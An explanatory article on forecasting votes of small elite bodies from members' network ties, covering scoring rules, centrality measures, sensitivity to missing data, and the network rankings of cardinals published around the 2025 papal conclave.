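# Forecasting the Decisions of Small Elite Bodies from Their Members' Relationships

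## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Research on forecasting the decisions of small elite bodies draws on political science, statistics and the study of social networks. An elite body is a group of people, from a handful to a few hundred, whose vote or consensus settles an important matter, such as the cardinals who elect a pope, the judges of a supreme court or the directors of a company. Forecasters usually ask somebody who knows the personalities. Some researchers instead try to predict what the group will do next from records of who served with whom, who promoted whom and who voted with whom.

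The form of a forecast depends on the kind of decision. When cardinals elect a pope or directors pick a chief executive, the forecast is a list of names with a probability for each. The list may run to dozens of names and still omit the winner. When a court votes on a case, there are two possible outcomes and the same few judges vote on case after case, so a forecaster can often predict each judge's vote as well as the result. When a board or a standards committee (a group that agrees on technical rules for an industry) considers a proposal, the outcome is also yes or no, but the rule for passing it matters as much as the members' opinions. Under a consensus rule, one determined opponent can block a proposal that nearly everyone likes, so the least willing member's view matters more to the forecast than the average member's. Members can also kill a proposal by never putting it to a vote,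 so the proposals that do reach a vote are mostly ones that were going to pass anyway.

These decisions are all hard to forecast. Members often deliberate in secret and influence one another, past cases are few, and nobody polls groups such as the cardinals.

A forecaster who knows exactly how likely each member is to vote yes can still get the odds for the whole body badly wrong by ignoring how members influence one another. Suppose nine judges each have a 60% chance of voting yes. If they decide independently, a majority votes yes 73% of the time and all nine vote yes about 1% of the time. If they always vote the same way, both figures are 60%.

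Real committees sit somewhere in between. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on difficult applications for new drugs and devices, and it publishes the transcripts. Panelists voted aloud in turn until 2007 and have voted simultaneously since. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 of these meetings, found that about 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote under the old rule and 26% under the new one. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) attributes the old pattern to copying. It estimates that around half of the panelists would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of the sequential votes were actually cast this way. The study of 563 meetings instead attributes most of the change to discussion. After accounting for how wide-ranging the discussion had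 been, it found no clear effect of the voting rule. The proposed explanation is that panelists who could no longer see others' votes before casting their own had more reason to question each other first. Under either explanation, someone who privately interviewed every panelist the day before would have predicted some of the votes wrongly.

### What a tie can mean

When there are no polls and members don't decide independently, a forecaster needs other evidence of how their decisions are related. Ties may provide it. A tie is a recorded relationship between two members, such as a shared committee, a past appointment or a business alliance. A network is the members of a body and the ties among them, treated as points and lines. Borgatti and Halgin (2011) stress in *On Network Theory* that researchers make the network by choosing which people to include and which relationship to count. Twelve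 directors linked by shared investments form a different network from the same twelve linked by shared schooling, and neither is the true one. Borgatti and Halgin also warn that sitting on the same board is only a stand-in for a social relationship. Serving on it may have brought two people together, or they may have been close before they joined.

A tie might help predict a vote for two main reasons. Members may influence one another, or the tie may merely reveal who already agrees. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with the old parental question about jumping off a bridge because your friend did. Ian might follow Joey off the bridge because Joey's example inspired him, or the two might be friends because both like danger. The tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily.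 *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with ties often share surroundings too. Two judges who read the same persuasive brief may vote alike without having spoken to each other.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone generally can't separate influence from similarity. Suppose Ann and Bob have a tie. Ann's vote last year is evidence of her hidden leanings, and the tie is evidence that Bob's leanings resemble hers. Since Bob's leanings shape his vote this year, Ann's old vote predicts his new one even if neither has ever changed the other's mind. Separating influence from similarity requires strong assumptions, a good measurement of the hidden traits, or ties that nobody chose.

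Most members of Iceland's parliament draw their seats by lottery each session, so they don't choose their neighbors. Lowe and Jo (2025), in *Legislature Integration and Bipartisanship*, used votes from 1991 to 2018 and found that two members of different parties were only about 0.5 to 1 percentage point more likely to vote alike when the lottery seated them side by side. The effect was robust only on contested bills and disappeared by the next year. Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica (2019), in *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting*, studied members of the same party who sat next to each other in the European Parliament. Sitting together made them 7% less likely to vote differently, and the effect persisted after the seating changed.

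These effects are small, which suggests that much of the predictive value of ties people choose comes from shared views. But a seat in a parliament with strong parties provides only mild contact, and evidence from the FDA panels suggests that a day of argument has a larger effect.

A tie between members that only reflects agreement predicts votes as well as one that produces it, so a forecaster can ignore the difference until something changes. If a respected judge switches sides for some private reason, we should expect the judge's allies to drift the same way if influence produced their agreement, and to stay put if they simply shared the same views.

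### Where the probabilities come from

Forecasts of elite bodies come from experts, from markets and from statistical models.

Experts forecast by judgment. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) breaks a proper forecast into a question with clear criteria for settling it, a numerical estimate, and a later check on whose estimate was best. Much commentary gives no numerical estimate. The paper also notes that experts tend to owe their standing to reputation, experience and communication skills, which don't guarantee accuracy. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a more disciplined method for cases with little data. Experts recall similar past cases and rate how similar each one is, and a facilitator averages the outcomes, giving the closest cases the most weight.

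In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The standard contract pays $1 if, say, a named candidate wins, and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a 30% chance. Anyone who thinks the real chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents by buying, and buying pushes the price up. Traders who stake more move the price more, so it doesn't weight their opinions equally. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) analyzes trading data supplied by the US exchange Kalshi for the 2024 elections. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home areas.

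Market prices also beat the poll-based models on the presidential race that year. On the Brier score, an error measure explained below (lower is better), the markets without tight betting limits got 0.166 to 0.185, and the three models got 0.241 to 0.252. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a month of daily scores on the national race depends on a single result, though Kalshi also did better in the battleground states and the Senate races. In 24 House districts, where the contracts drew under $250,000 in total, FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model did better, scoring 0.192 against the market's 0.241. A market on an obscure committee will probably look more like those House contracts.

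Prices also need some adjustment before they can be read as probabilities. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket and found that political prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the result corresponded to a real chance of roughly 83%.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects to this kind of forecasting altogether. It argues that world events rarely repeat, so there is no frequency to check a probability against, and that nobody can tell from a market price why traders bought. The objection about motives seems fair, especially for secretive bodies, where a jump in price could come from a leak or a rumor. The objection about unrepeated events is weaker, because although a single forecast of 30% can't be right or wrong, a forecaster who issues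 many can do better or worse than another.

A statistical model finds the weights on various features that best fit past decisions, then uses those weights to forecast the next one. The features can include ties between members. Some network methods skip the fitting and rank members by centrality, meaning any measure of how well placed a member is in the network, on the theory that well-placed members win.

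### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A forecasting model adds nothing unless it beats the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If a court has overturned 70% of the rulings it reviewed, anyone can give every new case a 70% chance of being overturned without knowing anything about it. For an election with four candidates and no useful history, the equivalent baseline is 25% each.

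The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The Brier score for several candidates, as *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to a software package called scoringrules, defines it, takes the gap between each candidate's probability and the result (1 for the winner, 0 for the rest), squares the gaps and adds them up. Lower is better for both. (For yes-or-no questions people usually count only one side, which halves the number. This is why *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as the Brier score for always answering 50%.)

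Take candidates A, B, C and D, and three forecasts. The logarithms are natural ones.

| Forecast for A / B / C / D | Brier, if A wins | Log, if A wins | Brier, if C wins | Log, if C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Cautious: 40 / 30 / 20 / 10% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.61 |
| Bold: 80 / 10 / 6 / 4% | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.54 | 2.81 |

The bold forecast scores very well if A wins and very badly if C does, but exaggerating worsens the score on average. A forecaster who believes the cautious numbers expects a log score of 1.28 from publishing them and 1.66 from publishing the bold ones, and lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule "strictly proper" if the honest forecast always has the best expected score. Both of these rules are strictly proper.

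The log score and the Brier score can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, because the log score depends only on the probability given to the winner, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability among the other candidates. The log score is infinite if the forecaster gave the eventual winner zero probability, so a papal election forecast should give some probability to "someone else".

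A score is hard to interpret alone because some decisions are easier to forecast than others. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that scores are directly comparable only across exactly the same set of cases. They describe a "skill score", which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. If A wins, the cautious forecast has a Brier skill of one third against the even forecast. If C wins, its skill is minus 0.2, so it did worse than the even forecast, which uses no information.

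AUC depends only on how a forecast ranks the cases. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. If C wins the four-way election, a forecast that ranked C third put the winner above one of the three losers, so its AUC is 1/3. The cautious and bold forecasts have the same AUC because they put the candidates in the same order. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) includes a proof that stretching or squeezing the probabilities without reordering them never changes AUC. AUC can also make a forecast look better than it is. In a field of 100, a method that ranks the eventual winner tenth has an AUC of 0.91, even though it ranks nine losers above the winner.

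A ranking without probabilities has no log or Brier score and can't be compared with a market price. "A, then B, then C, then D" fits both the cautious forecast and the bold one, whose log scores would be 1.61 and 2.81 if C won. One common way to turn a ranking into probabilities is to give each candidate a weight of e raised to the power b times the candidate's network score, then divide each weight by the total. With network scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, A's chance is 46% if b is 0.5 and 86% if b is 2. The value of b has to be estimated from past elections. The Manokhin paper treats this sort of rescaling as the fixable part of forecasting, which it is with thousands of past cases, but a body that has chosen eight leaders in a century has only eight cases from which to estimate b.

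### Forecasts made in advance and models fitted afterwards

An advance forecast is one that its author fixed before anyone knew the outcome. A model fitted afterwards may explain a decision well but have no power to predict the next one. This can happen even when the researcher is honest. If a researcher studies a past election with ten plausible candidates and tries 20 ways of defining ties and centrality, all of them worthless and independent of each other, there is an 88% chance that at least one will rank the winner first. A reader who sees only the successful definition will be impressed by a result that arose by chance.

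Advance forecasts avoid this, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose the cautious forecast above gave exactly the right odds in every election. Its average advantage over the even forecast would be about 0.11 on the log score, but chance would make the advantage vary so much between elections that it would take roughly 64 of them for the average to be two standard errors above zero. That many papal elections would take centuries. A court that decides dozens of cases a year can supply the evidence quickly, which is a good reason to expect firmer conclusions about courts than about conclaves.

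So researchers also test forecasting methods on past events. A fair test fits the model on earlier cases and scores it on later ones it never used. *FinForesight* (2026) contrasts live forecasting with "pastcasting", which poses questions that have already resolved and allows only evidence from before the result. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the answer can leak to an AI language model. The model may retrieve reports written after the event, or its training data may already contain the answer.

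Another leak affects human researchers just as much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that people who write questions about the past already know what happened next. For example, someone who lists papal candidates after the election will always include the man who won, even if they would have left him out beforehand.

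## Building a network from public records and ranking its members

Bodies that deliberate in secret often publish their committee lists, which a researcher can use to build a network and rank the members. Soda, Iorio and Rizzo did this for the cardinals who elected a pope in 2025 (*In the Network of the Conclave*, 2025). Their procedure is easier to follow on an invented body of five members, A to E, whose scores readers can check by hand.

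### From committee lists to ties

The researcher starts by deciding who belongs in the network and which relationships count as ties. Cardinals over 80 can't vote for a pope, but Soda and colleagues included them because these cardinals attend the meetings held before the vote. Someone studying a company board must decide whether to include a founder who has left the board but still phones the directors. Two people who served on a committee together ten years ago may now be close friends or have no relationship at all, so the researcher also has to choose how far back to look.

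The next step is to write down who sits on what. Suppose the five members have three committees: {A,B,C}, {C,D} and {D,E}. This list connects people to committees, and network researchers call it a two-mode network. Projection turns it into a network of people by giving a tie to any two who sit on the same committee. Let M(i,k) be 1 if member i sits on committee k and 0 otherwise. Then the number of committees that members i and j share is

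w(i,j) = Σₖ M(i,k) × M(j,k)

and i and j have a tie, written a(i,j) = 1, if they share at least one. The committee {A,B,C} produces the ties AB, AC and BC, and the two smaller committees produce CD and DE. The researcher can keep the counts w(i,j) as a measure of how strong each tie is, or discard them and record only whether a tie exists. Soda and colleagues computed their main scores without the counts.

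Researchers can then add other layers of ties. Soda and colleagues used consecration, the rite in which existing bishops make a priest a bishop, because a man may feel loyal to whoever consecrated him. They merged these ties with the committee ties into a single network. They ignored the direction of each consecration tie, although the senior man probably influences the junior one more than the junior influences him.

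### Three ways to score a member

The simplest score is degree, the number of ties a member has:

d(i) = Σⱼ a(i,j)

C has a degree of 3; A, B and D have 2 each; and E has 1. Degree counts every tie equally, no matter how important the person at the other end is.

Eigenvector centrality takes account of whom the ties are with. A member's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of everyone they have a tie with:

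x(i) = (1/λ) Σⱼ a(i,j) x(j)

Because each member's score depends on the scores of their contacts, the scores are calculated by repetition. Everybody starts with a score of 1. In each round, each member's score is replaced with the total of their contacts' scores, and then all the scores are divided by the largest. After one round the scores are just the degrees, rescaled: A, B and D have 0.67, C has 1 and E has 0.33. In the second round A and B rise to 0.83, because each has a tie to C and to the other, while D stays at 0.67. Further rounds settle at 0.82 for A and B, 1 for C, 0.57 for D and 0.26 for E. Once the scores have settled, the total of each member's contacts' scores is λ times the member's own score, and λ is 2.21 here. It is the largest eigenvalue of the grid of ties, hence the name. Scientific American's *The Math That Predicted the New Pope* describes the technique as related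 to the algorithm that made Google famous, which ranks a web page highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a member lies on the shortest route between two others:

b(i) = Σ p(s,t,i) / p(s,t), summed over every pair of other members s and t

Here p(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and p(s,t,i) is the number of those that pass through i. C lies on the only shortest path between A and D, A and E, B and D, and B and E, so it scores 4. D lies on the only shortest paths from A, B and C to E, so it scores 3. The other members score 0. Some formulas, such as the one in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025), count each pair in both directions, which doubles every score but leaves the ranking unchanged.

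D ranks fourth by eigenvector centrality, behind A and B, but second by betweenness, where A and B score zero. A, B and D each have two ties, but one of D's is to E, whose low eigenvector score adds little to D's. Being E's only contact adds a lot to D's betweenness.

A forecaster therefore needs a theory of how the body chooses. Soda and colleagues use eigenvector centrality to measure status, reasoning that ties to prominent people bring visibility and endorsements. They use betweenness to measure power to mediate, since someone who stands between camps can carry messages and may look like a neutral compromise candidate. Both theories are plausible, and we can't tell from the committee lists which one applies to a given election.

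### A composite coalition index

Soda and colleagues combined several features into a third score, which is meant to capture a member's ability to build a coalition. It is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

index(i) = w₁ × density + w₂ × d(i)/d(max) + w₃ × reach

Density is the share of possible ties within the member's own group that exist. It is included because a tightly knit group can organize early support. The middle term is the member's degree divided by the highest degree in the network. Reach is the share of the other groups in which the member has at least one tie.

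Computing the index requires dividing the members into groups. Soda and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for a division with high modularity. Modularity is the share of ties that fall inside groups minus the share expected if ties were placed at random and each member kept the same number of them. The algorithm divides the five members into {A,B,C} and {D,E}. Four of the five ties, or 80%, fall inside these groups, against 58% expected by chance, so the modularity is 0.22.

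Within each group, every member is tied to every other, so both groups have a density of 1. C and D each have a tie to the other group, so they get a reach of 1, while the others get 0. With equal weights, C scores 1, D 0.89, A and B 0.56, and E 0.44.

A ranking from a composite index depends on which measures the researcher combines and how much weight each gets. If degree gets all the weight, D drops back level with A and B. Soda and colleagues gave each of the three parts its own weight but did not list the weights in their article. Density is also an odd measure of one person's strength, because everyone in a group gets the same value, and a group of two connected people always gets the maximum.

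### What one new committee does

Suppose the body sets up a fourth committee, {B,D,E}. Projection adds the ties BD and BE, as D and E were already tied. The eigenvector scores below are relative to the highest scorer.

| Member | Degree before | Degree after | Eigenvector before | Eigenvector after | Betweenness before | Betweenness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
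| B | 2 | 4 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.84 | 4 | 0.5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 3 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

B replaces C in first place on all three measures. C has kept all its ties, but its betweenness has fallen from 4 to 0.5. A can now reach E through B without C. A can reach D through either B or C, so C gets half the credit for the pair A and D and none for any other pair.

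Whoever appoints the committees can therefore change the ranking with a single appointment. In a body where one leader makes the appointments, a member's high score may mostly reflect that leader's favor. The score might still predict who wins, but that wouldn't show that the member's contacts were the reason.

### Where the method breaks

A committee of n people produces n(n−1)/2 ties, so a committee of three produces 3 and a committee of 30 produces 435. The cardinals' 352 committee memberships produced 2,792 ties. Everyone on a 30-person committee gets 29 ties, even those who never attend, and all 30 raise one another's eigenvector scores. A group whose members all have ties with one another is called a clique. Shvydun notes that overlapping cliques also distort betweenness, lowering it for people inside a clique and giving disproportionately high scores to people who bridge two cliques.

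Large cliques can inflate their members' scores, and two adjustments partly correct for this. Soda and colleagues recomputed status using only the part of the network within two steps of each cardinal, which limits the inflation. Another option is to give each tie from a committee of n people a strength of 1/(n−1), so that each committee adds exactly 1 to a member's total, whatever its size.

Committee lists also omit friendships and rivalries. Suppose that in the original five-member network A and E are old friends, which no public record mentions. With that tie added, A draws level with C for first place on degree, eigenvector centrality and betweenness, and D's betweenness falls from 3 to 0.5. Two rivals who have spent years fighting on the same committee also get the same tie as two close allies. Public Discourse (2025), an online journal, objected that the analysis of the cardinals'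 network covers how the men are connected but can't account for what they think of each other. When Soda and colleagues added a few friendships that journalists had reported, the rankings barely moved, but so few ties are weak evidence about what a full list would do.

The groups behind the coalition index can also be unstable. After the fourth committee joins the five-member network, two divisions tie for the highest modularity, one grouping B with A and C and the other grouping B with D and E. With equal weights, A's coalition score is 0.5 and E's is 0.83 under the first division, and the scores swap under the second. Both divisions have a modularity of only 0.03, so the network barely has groups. The cardinals' network had ten groups and a modularity of 0.19, and Soda and colleagues warn that the coalition scores could vary substantially with the method of finding groups.

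Members may see the network differently from the analyst. Soda and colleagues acknowledge that a cardinal who looks central in their data may seem peripheral to his peers, or the reverse. This matters more if status wins votes because people notice it, since the outcome then depends on the network as voters perceive it. If betweenness works because messages pass through someone, the actual ties matter even if nobody has thought about them.

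### How much missing ties matter

Soda and colleagues expected the gaps in their committee records to be small and harmless, citing Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*. That study added or deleted people and ties at random in random networks, and found that the accuracy of centrality scores declined smoothly and predictably as the errors grew. When ties were missing, scores were less accurate in dense networks than in sparse ones, and networks that link everyone who served on the same committee tend to be dense.

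Shvydun ran a similar test on 113 real and fictional networks, most with fewer than 100 members, using 16 measures of centrality. About 44% of the networks linked film characters who share a scene, which is a projection much like the one for committees. Degree was the measure most robust to missing ties. Even after Shvydun deleted 30% of the ties at random, the rank correlation between the new and original degree rankings averaged at least 0.78, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Betweenness and most of its relatives were among the most sensitive measures, because removing one tie can reroute many shortest paths. Lucchese found the same for degree and betweenness in a Leiden University thesis that subjected six networks of company boards to 15 kinds of data error. Most of the errors barely changed how the boards were grouped, so the choice of grouping method may matter more for the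 coalition index than flawed records do.

The forecast depends on the top few members, though, so an average correlation across all members is not quite what a forecaster needs. Shen and Kolaczyk (2026), in *Consistent Identification of Top-K Nodes in Noisy Networks*, show that a faulty record can still identify the true leaders if the gap between them and the runners-up is large enough compared with the random errors. Suppose each real tie has a 10% chance of being missing from the record. If the true leader has 60 ties and the next member has 50, the record will put them in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time. If the next member has 55, the chance rises to about 8%, and with 59, to about 39%.

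Shen and Kolaczyk prove that no amount of this kind of data guarantees the right ranking once the gap between members is too small. Rankings are fairly safe in networks with a few dominant members, but not where everyone has a similar number of ties. Big committees give their members similar numbers of ties, which is a reason to distrust close rankings in projected networks. As errors grew in simulated networks of 1,000 members, eigenvector centrality also became unreliable at identifying the true top ten sooner than degree did.

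Shen and Kolaczyk also find that in sparse networks, false ties usually distort degree rankings more than missing ties do. Projection can create many false ties because it links every pair of members on a large committee, whether or not they have ever spoken. For degree rankings, these false ties may therefore be a bigger problem than missing friendships.

All these results assume that errors affect ties more or less independently, but real omissions come in clumps. A researcher who overlooks one committee loses all the ties it produced, and in the five-member example, overlooking {B,D,E} puts C first instead of B. Kossinets, in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, tested this kind of omission on a network of scientists who had written papers together. Leaving out whole groups made the network look more clustered than it was, and the choice of whom and what to include could dramatically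 alter the overall statistics. But *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) found that centrality scores were generally more reliable when the missing people came from the same community than when they were missing at random. The main exception was betweenness in networks with a few highly connected hubs.

The errors can also make important people look unimportant. *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data* (2025) compared an incomplete network with a statistical reconstruction of the full one and found that some people with no recorded ties were highly central. Someone who looks like an outsider in the committee lists may just have contacts elsewhere.

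Researchers can at least measure this uncertainty. *Joint Multiple Imputation of Node Attributes and Network Ties in R* (2026) notes that treating an unknown tie as absent can bias network statistics, and presents software that fills the gaps with plausible ties instead. Repeating this produces many versions of the network. If a member comes first in 95% of them, that ranking is robust to the missing ties. If first place varies among three members, a forecaster should treat them as roughly level.

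### The analyst's choices

A researcher also has many measures to choose from. *Assessing the impact of sampling bias on node centralities* reports over 100 centrality indices. In *Voting for Centrality*, Brandes, Laußmann and Rothe (2022) suppose that each member of a network prefers whichever candidate is closer to them in it. They give an example with 13 members in which one candidate would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Betweenness ranks a different member first, and closeness centrality, which scores members by how short their paths to everyone else are, ranks a third member first. So even if ties completely determined the votes, a standard centrality measure could give the wrong winner.

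The ranking depends on the choice of measure as well as the choices made earlier. In the enlarged example, with five members and four committees, B comes first on all three standard measures. But D and E now share two committees, and if the researcher counts that tie double, D comes first on eigenvector centrality, with B at 0.91, and C, the original leader, drops to fourth. D also comes first in total tie strength under the correction for committee size, because D sits on three committees and nobody else sits on more than two.

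Suppose a researcher must decide whether to count shared committees, whether to include past ones, whether to include non-voters and whether to add a second layer of ties, and then pick one of four measures. That makes 64 rankings. Many of them will be similar, but a lucky match is still much more likely than with a single ranking.

The cardinals' network shows how much these choices can matter. Soda and colleagues built it twice. The version they released before the election covered only senior posts, included past memberships and had 750 ties. The later one covered every committee member as of April 2025 and had 2,884 ties. They describe the results as generally convergent, and several names recur near the top. But the cardinal who ranked first as a mediator in the earlier version is not among the top 15 mediators in the later one.

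## The 2025 conclave as a test of network rankings

Soda and colleagues built two networks of cardinals. Only the smaller one can count as an advance forecast, because they published the larger one after the cardinals had chosen a pope. The winner looks much stronger in the larger network.

### The lists printed before the election

Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and the conclave, the closed meeting that elects a pope, opened on May 7. The 133 cardinals voted once that evening and could vote up to four times on each later day. A candidate needed two thirds of the votes, or 89. Participants swear secrecy and burn the ballots. The cardinals elected Robert Prevost on the fourth ballot, on May 8. Prevost, an American who ran the Vatican department that selects and supervises bishops, took the name Leo XIV.

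Soda and colleagues finished their first analysis on May 7 and gave it to the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* and to the website of Bocconi University, where they work. By the time the newspaper went on sale the next morning, the cardinals had voted once, but nobody outside the conclave knew the count.

This analysis linked 156 cardinals through their past and present senior posts in the Vatican, their consecrations and a few friendships that journalists had reported. Soda and colleagues also adjusted the scores for age. They made a smooth curve from the ages at which 16 earlier popes were elected, which ranged from 54 to 78, used it to measure how typical each cardinal's age was, and averaged that figure with his network score. They did not report how much weight they gave age, which is the analyst's choice. They published the top five cardinals on each of three measures. At the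 time, they called mediation power "information control".

| Place | Status | Information control | Coalition building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevost | Arborelius | Tagle |
| 2 | You | Parolin | Fernández Artime |
| 3 | Roche | Fernández | Lacroix |
| 4 | Aveline | Lacroix | Ambongo |
| 5 | Gugerotti | Tobin | da Rocha |

Prevost came first for status but missed the top five on the other two lists. The three lists contain 14 different names because only Gérald Lacroix of Canada appears twice. Soda and colleagues gave no rule for combining the lists, but they argue that a winner may benefit from being strong in several ways at once. A reader who applied that idea to the newspaper's lists would have picked Lacroix.

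If the rankings had no predictive value, the chance that the winner would top one of the three lists was 3 in 133, or about 2%, and the chance that he would be among the 14 names was about 10%. A stricter baseline assumes that the winner would come from the electors who worked for the Holy See, the Church's central government. Wikipedia's *Cardinal electors in the 2025 conclave* counts 29 of them. Rankings built from Vatican posts favor these men, and voters may favor them too because their jobs are important. Two of the three list leaders, Prevost and Luis Antonio Tagle, held such jobs, so under this baseline the chance that the winner topped a list by luck rises to 2 in 29, or 7%.

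Seven of the 14 network names are also among the 20 likely candidates from media reports listed in Wikipedia's *2025 conclave*. The other seven include the cardinal who became pope.

Suppose a good method would put the winner at the top of one of three lists 20% of the time. Prevost's first place was then about nine times as likely under a good method as under a worthless one, or about three times as likely on the stricter baseline. Someone who had given network rankings a 10% chance of being that good should now give them a 24% to 50% chance. That is a big change for one election, and it assumes that nobody singled out this method because it succeeded. If 20 groups had each published three worthless rankings, there would have been a 37% chance that at least one group had the winner at the top of a list. Scientific American, in an admiring article about the method, acknowledged that the success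 could have been a fluke.

Soda and colleagues did not present their lists as a forecast. In Bocconi's release before the vote, Soda said they did not claim to predict the outcome and called the model a tool for reading the context. In the journal article, they call the work a descriptive case study. The newspaper's bolder headline translates as "The algorithm that tries to 'guess' the vote". The first draft of the article, which Soda and colleagues posted online after the election, included the sentence "And in the end, the network got it right," but they dropped it from the journal version. Because they did not call the lists a forecast, the method could not really have failed, so it is hard to give it full credit for succeeding.

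### The fuller network, published afterwards

The second analysis covers 188 cardinals and 2,884 ties. Soda and colleagues collected the membership records on April 29, before the conclave, so the result could not have influenced the data, though it could have influenced their choice of analysis.

Prevost ranks first for status and eighth for coalition building in both the earlier draft and the journal version, but he rose from 11th to second for mediation. The difference comes from how Soda and colleagues calculated betweenness, their measure of mediation. The draft took the strength of each tie into account, while the journal version counted every tie equally. The draft disclosed that equal counting would put Prevost second, and equal counting is the simpler option. But Soda and colleagues made the switch after they knew who had won, and it moved the winner up nine places. The journal article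 also reports that using the strength of ties would not change the rankings substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the draft. Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, also rose from 13th to sixth for mediation, and Tagle rose from sixth to first.

According to the article's summary, a study released before the election found Prevost "central in multiple respects". That description fits the second analysis, but the pre-election analysis ranked him in the top five only once.

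Both analyses rank Prevost first for status and Tagle first for coalition building. But only eight of the 15 placings that the newspaper printed appear in the later tables of leading cardinals, which list 10 to 15 electors for each measure. Jean-Marc Aveline of Marseille was fourth for status in the newspaper and is 60th in the later network. Fridolin Ambongo of Kinshasa was fourth for coalition building and is now 77th. The first analysis included past posts, reported friendships and the age adjustment, and any of these might explain the gap. Anyone forecasting the next conclave would have to choose between the two methods, and one election can't show which is better.

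Prevost scored high because he sat on many committees. The draft shows him on ten Vatican bodies. Public Discourse notes that a much simpler analysis by Giovanni Sadewo, who studies networks of bishops, also pointed to Prevost. Sadewo counted the Vatican posts each cardinal held, and Prevost had eleven. The count has no clear date, so it can't serve as an advance forecast, but it does suggest that eigenvector centrality added little in this case. Soda and colleagues report that degree, a plain count of ties, also ranks Prevost first.

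Francis gave Prevost those seats. He made him a bishop in Peru, brought him to Rome in 2023 to run the bishops' department, and made him a cardinal the same year. Soda and colleagues note that Prevost's prominence came from appointments to official bodies, and that nobody can tell whether Francis was preparing a successor. The ranking could therefore have identified the winner for either of two reasons. Sitting on many committees may have introduced Prevost to voters, or the seats may only have reflected Francis's confidence in him, and the voters, most of whom Francis had appointed, shared that confidence.

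Some evidence counts against the first explanation. Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York recalls that before the conclave other cardinals kept asking him who Robert Prevost was, and that he did not really know. His account appears in a book on the election by the journalists Elisabetta Piqué and Gerard O'Connell, excerpted in the Catholic magazine America. Yet Prevost ranked first in the network by status.

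### Do consecration ties carry information?

The conclave network includes consecration ties partly because a bishop may share the outlook of the man who consecrated him. Baratto, Casanovas and colleagues tested that idea in *The Relationship Between Episcopal Genealogy and Ideology in the Roman Catholic Church*, published in June 2025, a few weeks after the election. They examined whether, among 245 living cardinals, those with linked consecrations hold similar views.

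Three bishops normally perform a consecration, one as principal consecrator and two as co-consecrators. Baratto and colleagues gathered written summaries of the cardinals' public statements on ten topics, such as priestly celibacy, migration and the Latin Mass. They used an AI language model to score each cardinal from −2 (strongly conservative) to 2 (strongly progressive) on each topic where he had a recorded view. The distance between two cardinals on a topic is the difference between their scores, from 0 to 4. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much smaller the distance was for linked pairs, and shuffled the distances among pairs to test whether chance could explain the result.

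Cardinals who had the same principal consecrator were closer in their views by 1.95 points on celibacy, 1.76 on questions about gay and transgender Catholics, 1.7 on liturgy and about 1 on the treatment of divorced and remarried Catholics. Sharing a principal consecrator had no such effect on migration, where cardinals from the same country agreed more. Sharing a co-consecrator seemed to matter on one topic, but that effect disappeared once the model accounted for a shared principal consecrator. The direct tie, in which one cardinal consecrated the other, had at most a borderline effect, and only on liturgy.

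The consecration layer in the conclave network consists of direct ties between living cardinals, and ties of this kind mostly failed to predict agreement. Sharing a principal consecrator, who may be dead, did predict it. Of the 31 cardinals with a shared principal consecrator and enough recorded opinions to compare, 15 had been consecrated by John Paul II, who died in 2005. They were consistently more conservative on gender, family and sexuality than the other 16. A network of only living cardinals leaves out John Paul II, so it cannot use him to connect the bishops he consecrated.

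A pope decides whom to consecrate, so the similarity may come from his choosing like-minded men rather than from his influence on them. Only 28 cardinals had a recorded view on celibacy, and direct ties between two cardinals with known views were rare, so the weak results for direct ties may only reflect a lack of data. Baratto and colleagues also tested many combinations of link and topic, so some would look significant by chance.

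Dropping the consecration ties from the conclave network improved Prevost's position, placing him first on all three measures in the journal version, and first, third and first in the draft. Two retired cardinals over 80, Giovanni Battista Re and Tarcisio Bertone, had the highest mediation scores in the full network because they had consecrated so many others. One election isn't enough to show that consecration ties are uninformative, but there is little evidence so far that including them improves the forecast.

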